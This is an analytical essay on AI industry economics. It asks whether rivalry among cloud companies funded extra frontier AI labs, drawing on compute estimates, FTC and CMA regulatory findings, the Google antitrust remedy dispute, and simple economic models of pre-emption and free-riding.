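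DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about six weeks after the full version of OpenAI's o1. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) counts R1 as having surpassed o1. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) says R1 ranked second among 105 models tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI, which may mean that o1 was still slightly ahead. On either account, a lab funded by a hedge fund had at least nearly caught up with one funded by Microsoft. By June 2026, some American companies were considering DeepSeek as a cheaper substitute for the leading American models, according to *Anthropic Is Too Expensive, Microsoft's AI Chief Warns* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

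OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length would work, so DeepSeek could concentrate on doing it cheaply. DeepSeek's costs are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI had to spend.

Meta's case shows that money does not guarantee a leading AI lab. Its advertising profits are comparable to a cloud company's, and at the end of 2025 it owned more AI computing power than OpenAI rented. Much of that computing power runs the systems that choose posts and adverts for Facebook and Instagram. In late 2025 Meta gave its AI lab a much larger share of the chips and offered leading researchers very high pay. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

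### Labs in between

Microsoft is only a minor investor in Mistral, a French lab that former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023. It invested €15 million in early 2024, when Mistral was already raising hundreds of millions from venture firms. According to the law firm Weil, the UK regulator accepted that this gave Microsoft no material influence. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. Cohere, a Canadian lab that builds models for companies that want to run them privately, raised about $500 million from a mix of investors in 2024.

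Mistral and Cohere have both survived, but neither is trying to build the best model. This is partly because they chose to sell to governments and banks that want control over their data and will accept a somewhat less capable model. A shortage of money may have led to that choice, since a lab that cannot afford the largest training runs has good reason to look for customers who don't need them. The two labs are the best available indication of what Anthropic might have become on a few hundred million dollars a year.

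Two newer labs had money from the start. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and raised $1 billion within three months without a product. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines in 2025, and within a year several of her co-founders had left for Meta and OpenAI. Both labs raised at least as much as Inflection, mostly from venture firms, so by late 2024 a well-known researcher no longer needed a cloud company to start a large lab. It is unclear whether either lab can reach the frontier with that kind of funding.

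### China's cloud companies and their labs

China is a second test case because Alibaba and Tencent also rent out computing power, compete with each other and develop their own models. Both invested in the country's new AI labs, often in the same ones.

| Lab | Alibaba | Tencent | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | About $800 million by March 2024 | Joined in August 2024 | Independent, with strong open models |
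| Zhipu | Invested in 2023 | Invested in 2023 | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Led a $600 million round in 2024 | Invested earlier | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| Baichuan | Invested in 2023 | Invested in 2023 | Turned mainly to medical AI |
| 01.AI | Invested in 2023 | None known | Stopped training the largest models in early 2025 |
| DeepSeek | None known before R1 | None known before R1 | First Chinese lab to rival OpenAI's best |

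Alibaba's investment in Moonshot, recorded in its annual report for the year to March 2024, bought about 36 per cent of the lab. The Financial Times reported that part of the investment was credit for Alibaba's cloud, much like Microsoft's investment in OpenAI the year before.

In the United States, each cloud company began with one main partner, and they started backing the same labs only in 2025. In China, this happened almost immediately. Of the five labs that Alibaba or Tencent backed, four had backing from both, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each company needed its own lab to compete with the other's. They seem more likely to have been spreading their risk and signing up customers for their servers. Rivalry could still have played a part, since neither would have wanted the other to be the only large shareholder in a successful lab.

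Baichuan and 01.AI both took money from Chinese cloud companies, but gave up competing for the best general model within about two years. When 01.AI did so, some of its researchers moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, an outcome similar to Inflection's. The first Chinese lab to rival OpenAI had taken no money from either cloud company.

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax did last as independent developers, however, partly for reasons other than cloud backing. Chinese city funds invested large sums in Zhipu, and both Zhipu and MiniMax later raised money from the public. American limits on chip exports also prevented any Chinese lab from simply outspending the rest on Nvidia's best hardware, which may have helped small labs keep up with large ones.

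### How many frontier developers there are

The number of frontier labs depends on how the term is defined. One workable definition is a developer that trains its own general-purpose models and has matched the best public model of the day within about a year of that model's release.

The model to match for 2023 is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year. By March 2024, Google had matched it with Gemini Ultra and Anthropic with Claude 3 Opus, making three labs including OpenAI. That same month, Inflection announced a model that scored slightly below GPT-4 on Inflection's own tests. Microsoft hired Inflection's staff 12 days later.

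About five labs count as frontier labs in late 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models tie at about 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, and calls the frontier a two-horse race. Google also qualifies, although Epoch AI judged it behind the other two at autonomous coding tasks in May. xAI and DeepSeek are less certain. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese trade article from August, includes xAI among four American AI giants, but it is more about companies than models. DeepSeek qualified with R1, and Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that open models like DeepSeek's were not far behind in quality.

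| Main source of money | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's own lab | Google | Google |
| An independent lab with a large cloud backer | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Other money | None | xAI, DeepSeek |
| Close to qualifying | Inflection | Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu |

The number of labs with a large cloud backer was two in both years, so all the growth in the count came from labs that Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not finance. This is consistent with the financing claim, which is about survival. If one or both of OpenAI and Anthropic would have fallen behind without cloud money, the late-2026 count would have been four or three instead of five. But it means that cloud companies kept existing competitors going and did not bring new ones to the frontier. Moonshot, which Alibaba backs, would be an exception if it qualified.

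Looser criteria give much higher counts. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with a list of 36 "major model providers". They used it to begin web searches going back to November 2022, so it still includes Inflection and Adept, but it leaves out Moonshot and Zhipu. The list shows that many organisations can train a useful model, which is much easier than training one of the best.

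Money, like ability, is concentrated in a few AI labs. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the venture firm Bessemer published a list of the 100 leading private AI companies. Nine were AI labs, and they accounted for 55 per cent of the list's total value, or $1.97 trillion (Buchanan, 2026, *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined*).

### Who has the compute

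Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's AI computing power the leading labs use. It measures all chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023) that would have the same peak speed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented |
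| Google DeepMind | Probably under 2 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta's lab | Roughly 1 million | Mostly Meta's own |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable, because the company published the electrical capacity of its data centres. The figures for Google and Meta are little better than informed guesses about how each company divides its chips between its lab and the rest of its business. Together the five labs probably used less than half of the world's total.

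The two labs with the best models in late 2026 rented their chips, while Google, Meta and xAI had their own data centres and were behind. Owning chips was evidently no great advantage over renting them, as long as a lab could rent enough. Anthropic rented largely from Amazon. A single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's own chips for Anthropic, perhaps half of Anthropic's total computing capacity.

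Companies other than Microsoft, Amazon and Google held more than half the world's AI chips, so in principle a lab could have rented from another supplier. The difficulty was how fast the number of chips it needed grew. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Inflection had announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s in 2023, a little over a fifth of OpenAI's total. To keep that proportion, it would have needed about 370,000 by the end of 2025.

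Epoch AI also works through what would happen if the two leaders kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose that they start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share after t years is then

20% × (4/3)^t

which comes to about 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that the industry could keep up such growth for so long. The compute left over for everyone else would still grow nearly fiftyfold in those five years, so other developers would have far more than they have now. They would just be much further behind the leaders, whose own compute would have grown about a thousandfold.

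### Whether a lab needed a cloud backer

Of the twelve labs in the first table, seven had a confirmed or reported investment from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and two of them were at the frontier in late 2026. Four others were independent labs with no such investment, and two of them were at or near the frontier. Taken at face value, these counts show no advantage from having a cloud investor.

These proportions are weak evidence. Moving one lab from one group to the other changes them a lot, and the groups are not alike. xAI and DeepSeek are in the comparison because they succeeded. Many start-ups without a cloud backer tried to train large models and failed, but comparisons rarely include them. Including them would make cloud backing look much more useful.

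Cloud companies' choice of which labs to back distorts the comparison the other way, making their money look more useful than it was. Suppose that strong labs have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the frontier and weak ones 10 per cent, with or without cloud money. If cloud companies back four strong labs and one weak one, and the unbacked group has one strong lab and four weak ones, then on average half of the backed labs and a fifth of the unbacked ones would succeed, even though the money had no effect.

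The size of the investment matters too. By the end of 2024 cloud companies had promised OpenAI $13 billion and Anthropic about $10 billion. Inflection's 2023 round raised $1.3 billion from all its investors combined, and Microsoft's stake in Mistral was tiny. No independent lab outside China that received several billion dollars from a cloud company has dropped out. Billions may have been enough to keep a lab going, but it is equally possible that cloud companies stopped investing in labs that disappointed them, as Microsoft did with Inflection, so that only successful labs reached such totals.

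Cloud money also affected the labs that had no cloud investors. Investors gave xAI $12 billion in 2024 because ChatGPT, which ran on Microsoft's machines, had shown what a language model could be worth. DeepSeek built on methods that better-funded labs had tried first. If no cloud company had ever backed a lab, the frontier would have been less advanced, and xAI and DeepSeek might have reached it more easily, but they might also have had less money and fewer ideas to work with.

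Even with these weaknesses, the cases rule out the simplest versions of the claim. Inflection had a cloud backer, a capable model and about as much money as Anthropic in mid-2023, but it failed because it had too few users, so cloud backing was not enough. xAI and DeepSeek reached the frontier or came close to it with money from other sources, so a cloud investor was not strictly necessary either.

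Every successful lab had a patron rich enough to pay for large amounts of compute before there were sales to cover it. Google's and Meta's labs had their parent companies, DeepSeek had Liang's hedge fund, and xAI had Musk and the investors who followed him. OpenAI's early patron was Musk and Anthropic's was FTX, but the labs lost or turned away these patrons, and cloud companies replaced them. Few founders can draw on a personal fortune or a hedge fund, and outside China, every lab that reached the frontier by the end of 2024 without one had a cloud company paying.

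## What competition authorities found

In 2024 and 2025, American and British competition authorities examined the cloud companies' dealings with AI labs. They could see more than journalists or researchers because they had the legal power to demand private contracts, emails and board papers. FTC staff set out to describe three partnerships, Britain's CMA had to decide whether certain deals counted as mergers, and the US Justice Department wanted a remedy for Google's monopoly in internet search. None of them was tasked with determining whether rivalry among cloud companies had raised the number of frontier labs, so their evidence on that point is incidental.

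### The FTC's study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand documents and written answers from a company without suspecting it of an offence. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for their agreements, their reasons for making them and any analysis given to senior managers of the agreements' effect on competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their study in January 2025.

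Staff combined or blacked out many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which cloud company wrote a given statement. The sums of money in the study came from press reports and company announcements.

| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Lab's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
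| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investment figures include both money promised and money paid. Microsoft's figure adds a reported $750 million from October 2024 to its $13 billion commitment. Microsoft had not paid that commitment in full by mid-2026. Anthropic's $4 billion commitment to Amazon predates Amazon's second $4 billion investment. Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it.

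### Terms of the partnerships

Each cloud company stood to gain if its lab became more valuable, and all three partnerships included revenue sharing, according to press reports. OpenAI's profit payments to Microsoft were reportedly capped at $92 billion. Brad Smith had projected a return of the same amount in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, so he may have been describing the most Microsoft could earn rather than the likely result. Some companies had also considered a cloud company buying its lab outright, though others were less receptive.

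The cloud companies' rights of control varied by partnership. In at least one, the cloud company's leaders could advise the lab, and in at least one, they received advance notice of important decisions. For a time, Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, and Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years.

Some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, and others required the lab to treat the cloud company no worse than anyone else. At least one effectively stopped the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. The lab also could not keep a substantially better model for its own customers. A cloud company that only listed a lab's models would have had less power to insist on such terms, which may be one reason to invest in the lab as well.

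Staff found documents suggesting that several companies considered their investments and cloud contracts linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the two. One cloud company also explained internally that it considered the risk small because it could rent the machines to other customers or use them itself if the lab could not pay.

Cloud companies have a reason to outbid other investors that has little to do with rivalry. If a lab raises $1 billion, spends it all on computing and then fails, a venture firm that supplied the money has nothing left, but a cloud company that supplied it still owns the chips and, in a shortage, can quickly rent them out again. This may help explain why Amazon offered Anthropic so much more than venture firms did in 2023.

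The labs also got help that ordinary customers would have struggled to buy. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and said in 2020 that it was among the world's five most powerful publicly known supercomputers. Cloud engineers met regularly with the labs to fix problems that were delaying their work. At least one lab wanted to train on data from its partner's products.

The labs also gave the cloud companies a great deal of information, including details of how they designed and trained their models. In at least one partnership, the companies exchanged employees, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another wrote that its partnership offered a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure that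 AI would need. Microsoft's 2019 board memo had made a similar case for having a demanding AI customer.

Nadella said publicly in 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue OpenAI's work if the lab disappeared. A cloud backer with such rights depends less on its lab than the lab does on the backer.

### Signs of rivalry in the documents

The emails from Musk's lawsuit reveal little about why Amazon and Google invested. The FTC had documents from both companies, and its staff quoted some passages about competitors. One cloud company wrote that working closely with its partner lab would improve its chips, networks and data centres, helping it "compete and win against tough competition" from a company whose name staff redacted. At least one saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major lab was not training only on a competitor's chips. One feared that if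 it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to develop the technology needed to run AI applications.

These passages support the claim that rivalry motivated the investments, but any of them could be Microsoft's, in which case they would not be evidence about Amazon or Google. Cloud companies wanted "the most capable models in the world" on their platforms, as one put it, but the remarks about chips and data centres show that they also competed to have a leading lab use and improve their hardware. Amazon and Google could each have wanted that from Anthropic even if their in-house models were good enough to satisfy cloud customers.

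### The three areas to watch

Staff ended by describing three ways the partnerships might affect competition. The first was through access to computing and skilled engineers. A cloud company with a stake in one lab might restrict the computing it supplied to that lab's competitors, though staff gave no example of this. They did find signs that large customers were crowding out small ones. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers on steep discounts were hoarding its scarce GPUs and using a disproportionate share of them. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing and could not commit to long contracts.

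The chip shortage is evidence against the idea that cloud money increased the number of labs, because chips promised to OpenAI or Anthropic were not available to anyone else. But many of the start-ups short of chips wanted to adapt models or train specialised ones, and few would probably have reached the frontier with a few more weeks of GPU time. Talent also limited the number of serious competitors. One company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model, so more money or chips might not have produced many more labs.

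Staff were also concerned that a lab would find it hard to leave its cloud company. Spending commitments and exclusivity bind the lab by contract, and software written for particular chips makes it harder to switch. Amazon's programming tools for its AI chips, for example, work only with those chips. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later, in December 2020.

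The study supports the view that the labs depended on cloud companies in 2024. Staff wrote that these companies were "by far the largest" source of funding and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic. But staff could not tell whether the labs might have obtained both without accepting the other terms. The labs may have had adequate alternatives even if they took the best offer available.

The last concern was that a cloud company could use its partner's sensitive information to improve its in-house models. One cloud company reported that its partner lab "continues to feel competitive threat" from it. A separate document discusses the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. Cloud marketplaces extend the problem to labs in which the cloud company has no stake, because the company can see which models its customers use and how heavily. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models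 in 2024.

In a blog post accompanying the study, FTC staff listed six questions for further work. They asked, among other things, about fees for moving data between clouds and whether cloud companies steer customers towards their own models. None of the questions was about how many labs would exist without the partnerships.

### Where the commissioners agreed and dissented

Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, issued separate statements and joined each other's. They voted to publish the study and dissented only from the section on areas to watch. Ferguson valued the company documents but doubted that such a quick, narrow study could support broad conclusions, even about the three partnerships. He advised readers to skip that section or treat it with great scepticism.

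Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection. She still thought the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had played a significant part in shaping AI markets. She was also concerned about free speech, and suggested that the agency might later examine whether agreements between these companies included terms that would restrict what consumers could say or see.

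The dissents were therefore about predictions, not what staff had found in the documents. Staff had themselves written that the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days after issuing his statement. In summer 2025, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* described the study's significance as uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the agency's priorities.

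### Britain's four merger decisions

The CMA can review a deal only if one business gains some control over another and the deal is large enough. In 2024, a deal was large enough if the target had UK sales of more than £70 million, or if the two businesses together supplied at least 25 per cent of some product or service in Britain.

British law recognises several levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. De facto control is a higher level, the ability to decide that policy without a majority of the votes. A move from one level to a higher one can count as a new merger.

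| Deal | Decision | Did the larger company gain control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes, over Inflection's team and its work | A merger, but no likely substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Outside the CMA's powers because the size tests were not met |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No, not even material influence | Outside the CMA's powers |
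| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control | Outside the CMA's powers |

The Inflection case was the only one to reach an assessment of the effect on competition. The CMA decided that a team and its know-how can count as a business even if the company they leave still exists. Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of British visits to chatbot websites easily met the 25 per cent test, but Inflection's chatbot had so few users that its loss made little difference to competition.

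The CMA judges a merger's effect by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody proposed an alternative, so it used the market as it stood before Microsoft hired Inflection's team. It also treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's. The CMA therefore took Microsoft's backing of OpenAI as given, and its comparison cannot show how many labs there would have been without that backing.

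### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the authority did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined share of any market were too small. The decision was therefore not a finding that Anthropic was independent.

Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and to raise concerns with them. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* describes another right that is redacted in the published full text. Anthropic had to tell Amazon first if control of the company might change hands, so that Amazon could make a counter-offer. Many investors would like such a right, especially those that fear a competitor might buy their partner.

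After the CMA cleared its partnership with Anthropic, Amazon said its investment was helping to "spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. This is close to the claim that cloud money increased the number of labs, but it comes from the investor, and the CMA did not test it. Anthropic had released Claude some months before Amazon first invested, so Amazon's money may have helped it grow or survive but did not bring it into the market.

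The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and it had no seat on Anthropic's board. Google could advise management on significant issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Weil notes that the authority relied particularly on Anthropic's ability to buy computing and sell its models elsewhere.

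According to the decision, Google and Anthropic signed the earliest version of the letter setting out Google's rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and three months before Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Google's relationship with Anthropic therefore did not begin as a response to either. Competition with Microsoft could still have led Google to invest more in 2023, and Microsoft had been backing OpenAI since 2019.

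### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, when Microsoft supported his return. It asked for comments that December but did not formally launch its merger inquiry until 4 March 2025, the day before it announced its decision, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

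Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This admission had little consequence, because the time limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed. The authority had not considered the deal worth investigating in 2019, when OpenAI had nothing on sale in Britain. It still had to decide whether Microsoft had since moved from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to controlling it.

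The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI, but describes a "high degree of material influence". Internal documents showed Microsoft using its position as OpenAI's largest funder to affect the lab's commercial policy. Its hold over OpenAI's supply of computing power also let it put significant pressure on the lab. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Redactions hide most of the details, including what Microsoft did in that case.

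Early in the inquiry, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. By autumn 2024 it was giving examples of how Microsoft used its hold over important inputs. OpenAI had an interest in playing down Microsoft's power at first, and in drawing attention to it later, when the two companies were changing the terms of their partnership. The CMA could check both accounts against internal documents, which outsiders could not do.

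There was also evidence that OpenAI could act independently of Microsoft. It had sought new investors, made deals with other companies and started selling a business version of ChatGPT to Microsoft's customers. The CMA found that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round and a $4.4 billion credit line from banks had reduced its financial dependence on Microsoft.

The CMA gave particular weight to the January 2025 change that let OpenAI get more computing power from companies other than Microsoft, so it might have decided differently a year earlier. It also warned that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns, because it had decided only that it lacked the power to review the partnership.

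Comparing the Google and Microsoft decisions suggests that a lab is more independent when it can use several cloud companies. Anthropic had non-exclusive agreements with Google and Amazon, while OpenAI had depended on Microsoft for nearly all its computing. If so, rivalry among cloud companies may have mattered more to Anthropic's independence than the size of any one investment. The comparison is incomplete, however, because the CMA never decided how much influence Amazon, a larger investor than Google, had over Anthropic.

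In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under its strictest rules for large digital platforms, and it planned to finish in about a year. The investigations concern the companies' power over cloud customers in general, so they also don't examine the number of AI labs.

### The proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes

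The Justice Department came closer to testing what would happen if a lab lost its backer. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November, the department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. The department reasoned that chatbots might become the first serious challenge to Google's search engine in years, and that Google could weaken that challenge by owning part of the companies developing them. This is almost the reverse of the claim that rivalry among the large technology companies financed competing labs.

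Anthropic objected in a February 2025 court filing. It argued that forcing Google to sell its stake could lower Anthropic's market value and make it harder to raise money for research and new products. It also said that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage.

Anthropic was an interested party, and it was addressing a narrower question than whether it could have survived without Google. Google had already paid for its shares, so selling them would not have taken that money out of Anthropic. The harm would have come from selling a large block of shares at once and from losing an investor that might provide more money. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic wanted to keep Google as a backer in 2025, but only weak evidence of how much it had needed one in 2023.

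Anthropic's fundraising at the time also suggests that the danger was limited. In early March 2025, while the proposal was still before the court, the company announced the $3.5 billion round led by Lightspeed. The threat of a forced sale had not deterred these investors, although they may have expected the department to back down.

In its search monopoly case against Google, the US Justice Department had demanded that the company sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped that demand on 7 March 2025 because, Reuters reported, evidence gathered since November showed a risk of unintended consequences in a developing field. It asked instead that Google notify the government before investing further in generative AI. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google could keep both Chrome and its stake in Anthropic.

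The Justice Department had accepted that forcing Google to give up its investment in Anthropic might do harm, which somewhat supports the view that cloud investment helped a competitor to OpenAI. But the department withdrew the proposal before the hearings on remedies, so the court never had to decide whether Anthropic was right about the harm.

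## Economic models of how many labs rival clouds will fund

No authority had to estimate how many frontier labs there would be if cloud companies had never invested in them. Economic models can show what would have to be true for rivalry to keep a second lab going, but not whether it was true, because that depends on profits only the companies know. The profits in the examples below are therefore illustrative, not estimates.

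### Buying a lab to keep it from a rival

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist might patent inventions it did not intend to use. A new technology can let a competitor into the market. The monopolist usually loses more than the newcomer gains, because two competing firms together make less profit than one firm alone. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) restate the result, the monopolist patents and shelves the technology if that costs less than the profit it keeps by preventing entry.

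The reasoning carries over to AI labs with one change. Gilbert and Newbery's newcomer earns nothing without the invention, whereas a cloud company without a partner lab still rents out servers. Suppose there are two cloud companies, and each lab works with only one of them. Let

- a be a cloud company's profit if it has a partner lab and its rival has none,
- b be its profit if only its rival has a partner, and
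- c be its profit if both have one.

One company, the leader, already has a partner when a second lab starts looking for money. If the other company, the follower, wins the second lab, its profit rises from b to c, so it will pay up to c − b. If the leader takes the second lab as well, it earns a instead of c, so it will pay up to a − c to keep the lab from the follower. The follower wins if c − b is greater than a − c, which is the same as

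2c > a + b

The left side is the two cloud companies' total earnings when each has a partner, and the right side is their total earnings when the leader has both labs. Two separately backed labs therefore survive only if the cloud companies earn more in total when each has a partner.

| | Lower gain from being alone | Higher gain from being alone |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 10, 3 and 7 | 12, 3 and 7 |
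| Follower will pay c − b | 4 | 4 |
| Leader will pay a − c | 3 | 5 |
| Result | Two labs with separate backers | One company buys both labs |

The result changes when *a* exceeds 11. In the right-hand case, the leader gains from denying the lab to the follower, even if it has no use for the lab's models, so it might close the lab or merge it with its first partner.

Several features of the AI market affect which case is more realistic. If customers readily move to whichever cloud has the best model, being the only cloud company with a lab partner is very valuable, so a is high. The value of c is high if AI brings new spending to both cloud companies or if the two labs serve different customers. A shortage of chips also favours two labs. A cloud company that can already rent out every chip it installs, as Amazon nearly could in 2026, has little room for customers it takes from a rival, so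 it gains little from being the only one with a lab partner.

Even if the follower outbids the leader, the lab may not survive. If the second lab in the left-hand case needs 5 to stay at the frontier, the follower's 4 is not enough, and other investors would have to supply the rest. If the lab needs only 2, the follower would have paid that without a competing bid. The leader's interest then raises the price to 3, which gives more money to a lab that would have survived anyway. OpenAI's move to Azure in 2016 looks like this second case, since competition between Microsoft and Amazon got it cheaper computing while donors were paying its bills.

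In the same model, a rival's deal can make a cloud company more or less willing to invest. Let s be each company's profit when neither has a partner. A company would pay up to a − s to be first and c − b to catch up. In the left-hand case, catching up is worth 4. If s is 7, being first is worth only 3, so a rival's deal makes the company more willing to invest. Once both have invested, each earns 7 again, minus what it paid the labs. If s is 5, being first is worth 5, so the rival's deal makes the company less willing. The usual account of 2023, in which Google and Amazon hurried to answer Microsoft, rests on the assumption that AI partnerships mostly moved customers from one cloud to another. If AI mainly created new business, Google and Amazon might have invested as much or more had Microsoft stayed out.

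### Why buying up labs is hard

In a *Comment* on Gilbert and Newbery's paper, Salant (1982) pointed out that their result holds only if nobody can transfer the patent. In the right-hand case, a follower that could resell the lab might buy it and then sell it to the leader for up to 5, so the leader could end up with both labs without winning the first auction. For AI labs, selling access matters more than selling the lab. If a cloud company can offer customers the models of its competitor's partner, it has less need for a partner of its own.

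Gilbert and Newbery also assumed a predictable race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, note that in such a race even a tiny lead lets one firm behave like a monopolist and still shut out its rival. In other models of the period, a firm's past research doesn't affect its present chance of a discovery, so no firm can get ahead and all compete hard until one succeeds. AI research resembles both kinds of model in some ways. Labs build up skill and computing power, but DeepSeek matched or nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within about six weeks of o1's full release, so a cloud company that tried to buy up the competition could easily buy the wrong labs.

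The leader might also not know which labs to buy. Tauman and colleagues study a monopolist that is unaware of some competing technologies because outside inventors hold them. DeepSeek, funded by a hedge fund in China, was such an outsider to American cloud companies. Even when the leader can identify every lab, its costs rise with the number for sale. In the right-hand case, it gains 5 from remaining the only company with a partner, and outbidding the follower for one lab costs just over 4. If two labs are for sale, it must spend just over 8 to keep the same gain of 5. Researchers can also resign and start another lab, as several of OpenAI's did, whereas a patent stays with its buyer.

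The model also assumes that the leader is free to buy both labs. Microsoft could not simply have bought Anthropic in 2023, because competition authorities would probably have objected and Anthropic's owners might have refused. The survival of two labs is therefore consistent with 2c > a + b, but also with a leader that wanted both and could not get them.

The licence-and-hire deals of 2024 come closest to pre-emption, because each ended a lab's independent attempt to build frontier models, but they look more like recruitment. Microsoft, Amazon and Google put the people they hired to work on the companies' own models, and Inflection and Adept had too few customers to be worth buying just to keep them from a rival.

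The assumption of exclusivity fits the facts worst. Microsoft had a nearly exclusive arrangement with OpenAI for several years, but Anthropic was working with both Google and Amazon by the end of 2023.

### When every cloud company sells every model

By October 2026 customers of all three cloud companies could get models from both labs, though not on equal terms.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
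|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | On sale since 2023 | On sale since mid-2026 | Limited preview from 21 October 2026 |
| Anthropic's models | On sale since the November 2025 investment | On sale since 2023 | On sale since 2024 |

OpenAI's models reached Amazon's customers after Microsoft gave up its remaining exclusive rights in April 2026. Google began offering them in October. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reports that Google's customers will be able to pay for them with money they have already committed to spend on its cloud. At first, Google offered three models, only to invited businesses and only for development and internal testing, according to *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (EconoTimes, 2026). Google planned a general release within weeks.

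When labs are not exclusive, the problem is that each cloud company may wait for another to pay, rather than that one company may buy all the labs. Suppose a further lab would cost 4 and be worth 3 to each of the three cloud companies, because a wider choice of models attracts customers and competition among labs lowers their prices. The lab is worth 9 to them in total, but a company that paid the whole cost alone would lose 1. Economists call waiting for others to pay free-riding, and it can leave a project unfunded even though everyone would gain from it.

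A cloud company will pay to fund a lab only if it gets something that other cloud companies do not, such as shares in the lab. Suppose it invests 4 and receives shares with an expected value of E. Since it also gains 3 from selling the lab's models, it breaks even when E is 1. An investor without a cloud business needs E to be at least 4.

| Expected value of the shares | Would an ordinary investor pay? | Would a cloud company pay? |
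|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No | No |
| Between 1 and 4 | No | Yes, but it would rather a competitor paid |
| Above 4 | Yes | Yes |

A lab's survival depends on cloud money only in the middle row. That row fits Anthropic's funding history fairly well. Cloud companies offered it billions in 2023, and ordinary investors are not known to have done so before 2025, though Anthropic may not have asked them sooner.

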